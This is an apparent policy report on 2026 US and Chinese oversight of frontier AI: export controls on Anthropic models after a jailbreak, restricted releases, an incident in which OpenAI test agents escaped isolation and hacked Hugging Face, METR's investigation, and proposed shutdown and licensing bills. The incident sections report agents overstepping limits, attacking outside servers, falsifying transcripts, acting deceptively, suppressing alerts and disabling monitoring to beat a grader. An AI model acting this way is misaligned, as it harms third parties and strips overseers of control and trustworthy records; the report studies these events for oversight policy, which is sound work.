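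Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, in a second letter that let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Slaughter and May puts the list at more than 100 American organisations and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

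On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of attempts but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter also recorded Anthropic's promises to deter and address security risks proactively and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

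Under the arrangement, Anthropic says it will give officials early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and supply staff and computing power for government testing. These commitments go further than the executive order, under which a developer can decline. It is hard to call them voluntary, because Anthropic made them just after the government had shown that it could take the company's best product off the market in an afternoon.

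### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected it might have to release the model in stages. Officials went further, limiting the first release, on June 26, to around 20 partners, each of which they had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

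Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" and that the company had told officials this was not its preferred long-term model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* quotes the memo and concludes that the case shows how voluntary the review really is. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, and it planned a general release within weeks.

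Altman's objection has merit because an official who approves each buyer can help or hurt the developer and decide which of two competing buyers gets the better tool. No published criteria governed these choices. Releasing a model in stages is easier to defend. Anthropic had done so voluntarily with Mythos, because a few weeks' head start lets hospitals, banks and software makers repair flaws before criminals can look for them. Under the executive order, developers and officials are supposed to pick the early partners together.

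### How export law reached a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting sensitive civilian technology. Normally the department publishes a list of controlled items. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department has used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The "deemed exports" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Together these rules meant Lutnick could act in one afternoon.

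It is doubtful that export controls fit an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department for the first time treated a model as a controlled item and its use over the internet as an export. A user of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software, without any transfer of the technology or source code, is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

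The department might answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this answer would probably fail in court. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

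One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on concerns the risk that technology will reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he used it to restrict Canadians as much as Russians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the four House members asked whether the department had followed the provision's consultation process.

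Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offered the government a better argument. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build attack software might count as technology. That could justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

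Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who commented afterwards were mostly more sceptical. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the framework was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide and the government free to impose similar controls again.

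### The case for an emergency power

Both sides of this dispute support some kind of emergency power. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, presents the government's case as one of two possible views of the June order. On that view, a fast, sweeping suspension was the cautious choice because officials who concluded that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities could stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such a power days earlier, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, told CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, that voluntary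 frameworks were not enough.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This argument is strong for downloadable software and open-weight models, but weaker for Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic could cut off, and did in less than five hours. A mistaken shutdown of such a model can also be reversed, although it harms customers in the meantime. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the sudden loss of the models weakened allies' cyber defences.

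The government went from Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. No one had yet reported harm from the jailbreak, so by the measure used here the government acted *before harm*. A licensing system that took a month to consider each jailbreak would be of little use against a serious one.

Government and company specialists examined the report together only after the model was offline, over the following two weeks. Before that, the decisive contact was the Treasury secretary, who does not oversee AI testing, and the original finding came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which also sells cloud services. A better law could still let the government act quickly by allowing a brief suspension on thin evidence, but the suspension would lapse unless officials showed their evidence to technical experts within days.

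The government also failed to explain why it singled out Anthropic. One official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration. That standard is coherent for the underlying model, but it does not explain an order prompted by a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic's evidence, showed nothing beyond what weaker, commercially available models could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made it easier to suspect a grudge. Published criteria would have helped show whether that suspicion was justified.

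### A private framework and a public promise

On August 4 the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to end the confusion over the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House kept the resulting framework private, which annoyed smaller developers. In September a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Small companies can't plan for a framework they can't read, while their largest competitors attended the meeting.

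In public, the administration moved towards self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access
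- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors

Unlike the June order, the monitoring covers training as well as release. But the accord creates no legal duty, gives the government no right to see the audit results, and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start". The text allows that its measures might become law over time, and a bill in Congress already contains many of them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries a legal risk because private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI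 development.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal policy but has no licensing power of its own. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due on February 1, 2027, if the count starts from the announcement.

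### China's mandatory filing

China requires review before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. The regulator's provincial office examines the application first, and the national office then decides. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. Applications built on a model that has already passed go through a simpler registration.

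The assessment deals mainly with what a service says. A technical document from February 2024 required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

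Providers know most of these requirements in advance, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. But the system serves political censorship as well as safety, and it is a poor way to find the most dangerous models, because developers must file for a modest chatbot but not for a powerful model they use only internally. The American review has the same weakness, since officials in both countries examine a model when a company wants to offer it to others. By then, the company may have been using it for months.

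## The 2026 OpenAI break-in and outside monitoring of AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but failed. Around 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents obtained passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code.

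OpenAI describes the model that carried out most of the attack as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so neither the American review before release nor the Chinese filing would have covered it.

### Who noticed, and when

A technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 traces the problem back to May.

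| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
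| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack. In July they fixed the flaws they had found, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the agents were using a shared message board, or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response.

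Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it publicly disclosed the incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect the intrusion to its own test, partly by comparing stolen passwords with Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had been less alert or less open, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the link.

Two people familiar with the events told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible after Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI's report gives the date as July 20. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

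It is also unclear when OpenAI first told the government. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI approached it about the attack. By July 23 someone had briefed Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But when Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with any agency, the company named none in its written reply.

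### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at the company, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

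Their work changed the public explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents attacked to get the test's answers. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked, so hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

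OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the incidents in May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The scope also left out matters that a regulator would probably want to know about first. According to a summary with the same title by Redwood's investigator, Greenblatt (2026), these included whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

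The investigators also could not question the model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI had stopped running it by July 25, four days before they arrived, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

Three people had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI to analyse it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the falsifications METR saw were only small tests that were easy to spot.

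OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how it drafted and redacted the report.

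That admission supports the critics. One LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice to fill gaps in its data. OpenAI deserves credit for that, since it could have refused. But the Safety Board does not need an airline's permission to investigate, and the airline cannot edit its report.

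### California's lawsuit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both claims rest on general laws that long predate frontier AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control. He calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

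Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the changes include monitoring systems and secure places for testing, and that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, negligible for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than either sum.

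OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. As of early December, the case is at an early stage.

The suit could reveal more than METR's visit did, because the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records and its employees to testify. But that process can take years, and the suit began four months after the attack.

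### Incident reports

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has blamed the law's 10^26 threshold instead. If KQED is right, lowering the threshold would not make the attack reportable, so the 15-day deadline still would not apply.

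A stricter rule would also cover near misses, such as the alerts of June 27 and July 5. Regulators could then have learned of the problem before Hugging Face was attacked. After the attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

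Without such a duty, the companies that disclose most look worst. When KQED published its report in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents or may have kept them private.

A company can also only report the incidents it notices. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

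### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor usually visits at intervals and checks whether a company has followed its own rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed more continuous oversight by embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes them in a plan for legislation.

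The advantage of an embedded evaluator is being there during an incident. One at OpenAI in June could have asked why the hacking test continued after the first alert. METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack, when the main model was already locked away.

Embedded evaluators would need the right to choose their own questions and to report to the government without the company's approval. Otherwise they would face the same pressure as METR, whose future access depends on the companies it examines. They would also need substantial resources, since METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to study less than a week of activity from one set of tests.

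Companies have taken smaller steps since September, such as promising an external auditor in the White House accord. OpenAI now writes safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It reviews a model before its own staff can use it and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These reviews would have covered the research model, but OpenAI conducts them itself.

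### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what an outside reviewer can learn when a company shares some of its private evidence. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report covers AI research done by AI, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

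METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

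METR's reason for agreeing matters because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued in August that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable model weakens the case for continuing.

METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The private material did not let METR establish whether the models were misaligned.

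METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on private material, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In both cases METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic change anything.

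### The dismissal of three researchers

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will speak frankly. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

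The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model. But employees will probably tell evaluators less if they don't know which conversations might get them fired.

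Whistleblower law may not protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with the power to deal with it. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. If a law gave evaluators a formal role, it could also protect the employees who talk to them.

### Stopping a model

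OpenAI has halted its own work several times in 2026, and these episodes show what obeying a government's stop order might involve. One lesson from the slow shutdown in July is that a company cannot stop a model quickly if it does not know everywhere the model is running. OpenAI began stopping the hacking test soon after the alert of July 19. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work with the research model and closely related models, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

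In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also now requires staff to halt a flagged process unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The expanded monitoring takes up about 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, The Next Web reports.

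OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

In July, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. At that rate, they would send about six in 35 seconds and 300 in half an hour, and could have sent more than 100,000 in the eight days between the start of the break-in and the alert of July 19. A fast switch is useful, but most of the delay in July came before anyone decided to use one.

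A stop order would also have to cover the model's weights, because a developer can use them to restart a halted model. In July OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies it found elsewhere. A government that ordered such a shutdown would need inspectors or a technical check to know that no copy was still running.

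## Proposed US laws to license, slow or ban frontier AI training

Congress has never passed a law written to let the government stop an AI training run. Four proposals from the second half of 2026 would give officials new powers over frontier models. Two are bipartisan House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The third, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar and would impose a pause and then a permanent ban. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at most or all mental tasks. The fourth is an outline for legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on November 30.

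| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What officials could block | Heaviest penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Model above 10^26 FLOP that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use, release | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Introduced July 23; before two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Serious incident with a model that took over $100 million of compute | Secretary of Homeland Security | Running the model, user access | $20 million a day | Introduced July 23 |
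| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | 10^25 FLOP for the pause; superhuman or dangerous abilities for the ban | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Training, internal use, release | 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of the company | Introduced September 23 and 24; in committee in both chambers |
| Amodei's outline | Advanced models judged unsafe | Government, with outside testers | Training, release, early use to build a successor | For a future bill to set | No bill yet |

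### Registration and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of California's SB 53 into federal law and supervise the largest companies more closely. A developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 FLOP counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. This test is close to the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but it exempts companies whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP.

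Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Registration is weaker than a licence because the company only files a statement of its owners and contacts and pays a fee. The specific penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a large developer. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which would matter more than the fine.

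Very large developers would also have to hire a private assessor licensed by the department. The assessor would see unredacted records, report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as release. It would send its reports to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit them first, as OpenAI could with METR's reports. The assessor would have to judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits, such as faster drug discovery, to outweigh its catastrophic risks, such as a small chance of a pandemic.

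An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The harm in question is on the same scale as in California's law, and the risk must be present or impending. The Secretary could then act in stages:

1. A provisional order can suspend training, internal use or release for up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
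2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. No court can review a provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds.

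The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so similar restrictions under this bill could begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence. However, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to use export law instead would have to give a different reason.

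The bill also lets the department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which is a serious flaw. As algorithms improve, equally capable models will take less compute to train, so only a lower threshold would keep covering them.

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as those it would override. In exchange, the federal incident rule would be broader than California's because it covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in within 72 hours if the model involved took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. States could still enforce their general laws, including the ones California is using to sue OpenAI.

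### Shutdown after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the narrower problem of whether a company can turn its model off. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a draft by July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law ensures the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

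The bill covers companies that sell access to a large model and earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that an incident had occurred. Incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million also counts.

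The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and officials would check by inspection or other technical means. Such a check might have found the copy of OpenAI's research model that kept running in July. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court.

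The bill may undo much of this by excluding anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's test plainly did not, but "structured testing" is left undefined. OpenAI could therefore argue that an attack on another company's servers was exempt because it began in a hacking test.

### A pause and a permanent ban

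Sanders and Casar's bill would require developers to get permission before starting work. It would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not already on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Unless the law made an exception for repairs, a developer could not fine-tune a released model to fix a safety flaw.

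The pause has no fixed end. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, but that would keep the pause in force, perhaps against the president's wishes.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would submit plans before building a model and get approval before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also enforce the permanent ban on superintelligence and supervise the destruction of any that had been built. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies, meaning forced dissolution,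 according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### Waiting before the next model

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is mainly a request to develop ways to slow down, and it leaves open when to use them.

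Amodei's position has moved in the same direction. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that officials vet releases much as they vet aircraft. The November outline extends government control to training. Common Dreams lists its five elements: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing, embedded evaluators, mandatory safety thresholds and a waiting period. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

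How much would the wait slow a company down? Its researchers would not be idle, because they could still use the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *s* times as fast. In a wait of *W* days they do work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the delay is *W* × (1 − 1/*s*). For a 90-day wait:

- if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the delay is 30 days
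- if it makes research 3 times as fast, the delay is 60 days
- if it makes research 10 times as fast, the delay is 81 days

The rule therefore has little effect while AI adds little to research, and much more once AI speeds research up dramatically. It also limits a series of models, each helping to build the next, to about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI calls these waiting periods "too fast", and four generations a year would leave little time to study any of them.

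Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a different idea on the same day as Amodei. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, with Pachocki's perplexity measure as one way to judge this. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But an agreement among companies would not give the government power to enforce it, and a company that expects a rival to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

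### One model under the four schemes

Suppose a very large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This takes 100 days on about 58,000 H100s at the rate assumed earlier. Staff start using the model on day 100, partly to design its successor, and the company plans to release it on day 150.

| Stage | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Sanders and Casar's bill | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
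| Training starts | Company must have registered; emergency order possible | No stage at which officials approve training | Illegal during the pause; later needs authorisation | Risk assessment first; government could block |
| Internal use, day 100 | Outside assessor; emergency order possible | Shutdown order after an incident | Illegal if the model meets the ban's definition | Second risk assessment |
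| Work on the successor | No separate rule | No separate rule | New plan for the successor | Must wait until day 160 to 190 |
| Release, day 150 | Published report; emergency order possible | Shutdown order after an incident | Needs the department's approval | Outside tests; government could block |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill stops this project by default. Amodei's outline gives the government a chance to stop it before training, while the FRONTIER Act lets it continue unless officials find an emergency. It is unclear whether the Secretary of Commerce could intervene before the run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 50, because the Act defines a frontier model by the compute already used to train it but counts a company as a frontier developer once training has begun.

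Because of the waiting period, customers could use the model from day 150, at least ten days before its maker could use it to build a successor. If the rule did not cover customers, a rival could rent the model for its own AI research during those days.

Suppose better algorithms let the company build an equally capable model with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic's 2026 models show is realistic. The FRONTIER Act would no longer apply to that model. The Kill Switch Act might not either, because the run would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $87 million at an H100 rental price of $2.50 an hour. Lower rental prices would exempt even larger runs, though the bill directs officials to update its definitions every year. Sanders and Casar's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still cover the model.

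### Objections and replies

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is that a leading company will shape rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Size thresholds partly address this concern. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone, according to a statement from the office of Rep. Obernolte, its lead sponsor. But the largest companies could still influence their own regulator, and under the bill they would choose and pay their assessors.

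Some supporters of regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so approving them one at a time would give risky work "a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts Anthropic's sincerity, saying the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. According to thezvi, Amodei now says a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Whether Anthropic lobbies for such a bill will be a better test of its sincerity than the essay.

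Casar objects that slowing down is not enough when the goal itself is unsafe: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large and companies can build AI safely. The claim about safety matters most, and thezvi points out that Amodei never explains why he believes it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report makes that claim harder to accept on trust.

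All four proposals would give officials power that they could abuse. The FRONTIER Act would leave the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who must consult the department's AI security chief but can ignore the advice. The act's written findings, expiry dates and reports to Congress would make it riskier for an official to use this power for a vendetta. Fable 5 had none of these protections. The Sanders–Casar bill would concentrate more power, because one department would write the rules, approve the models and order their destruction.

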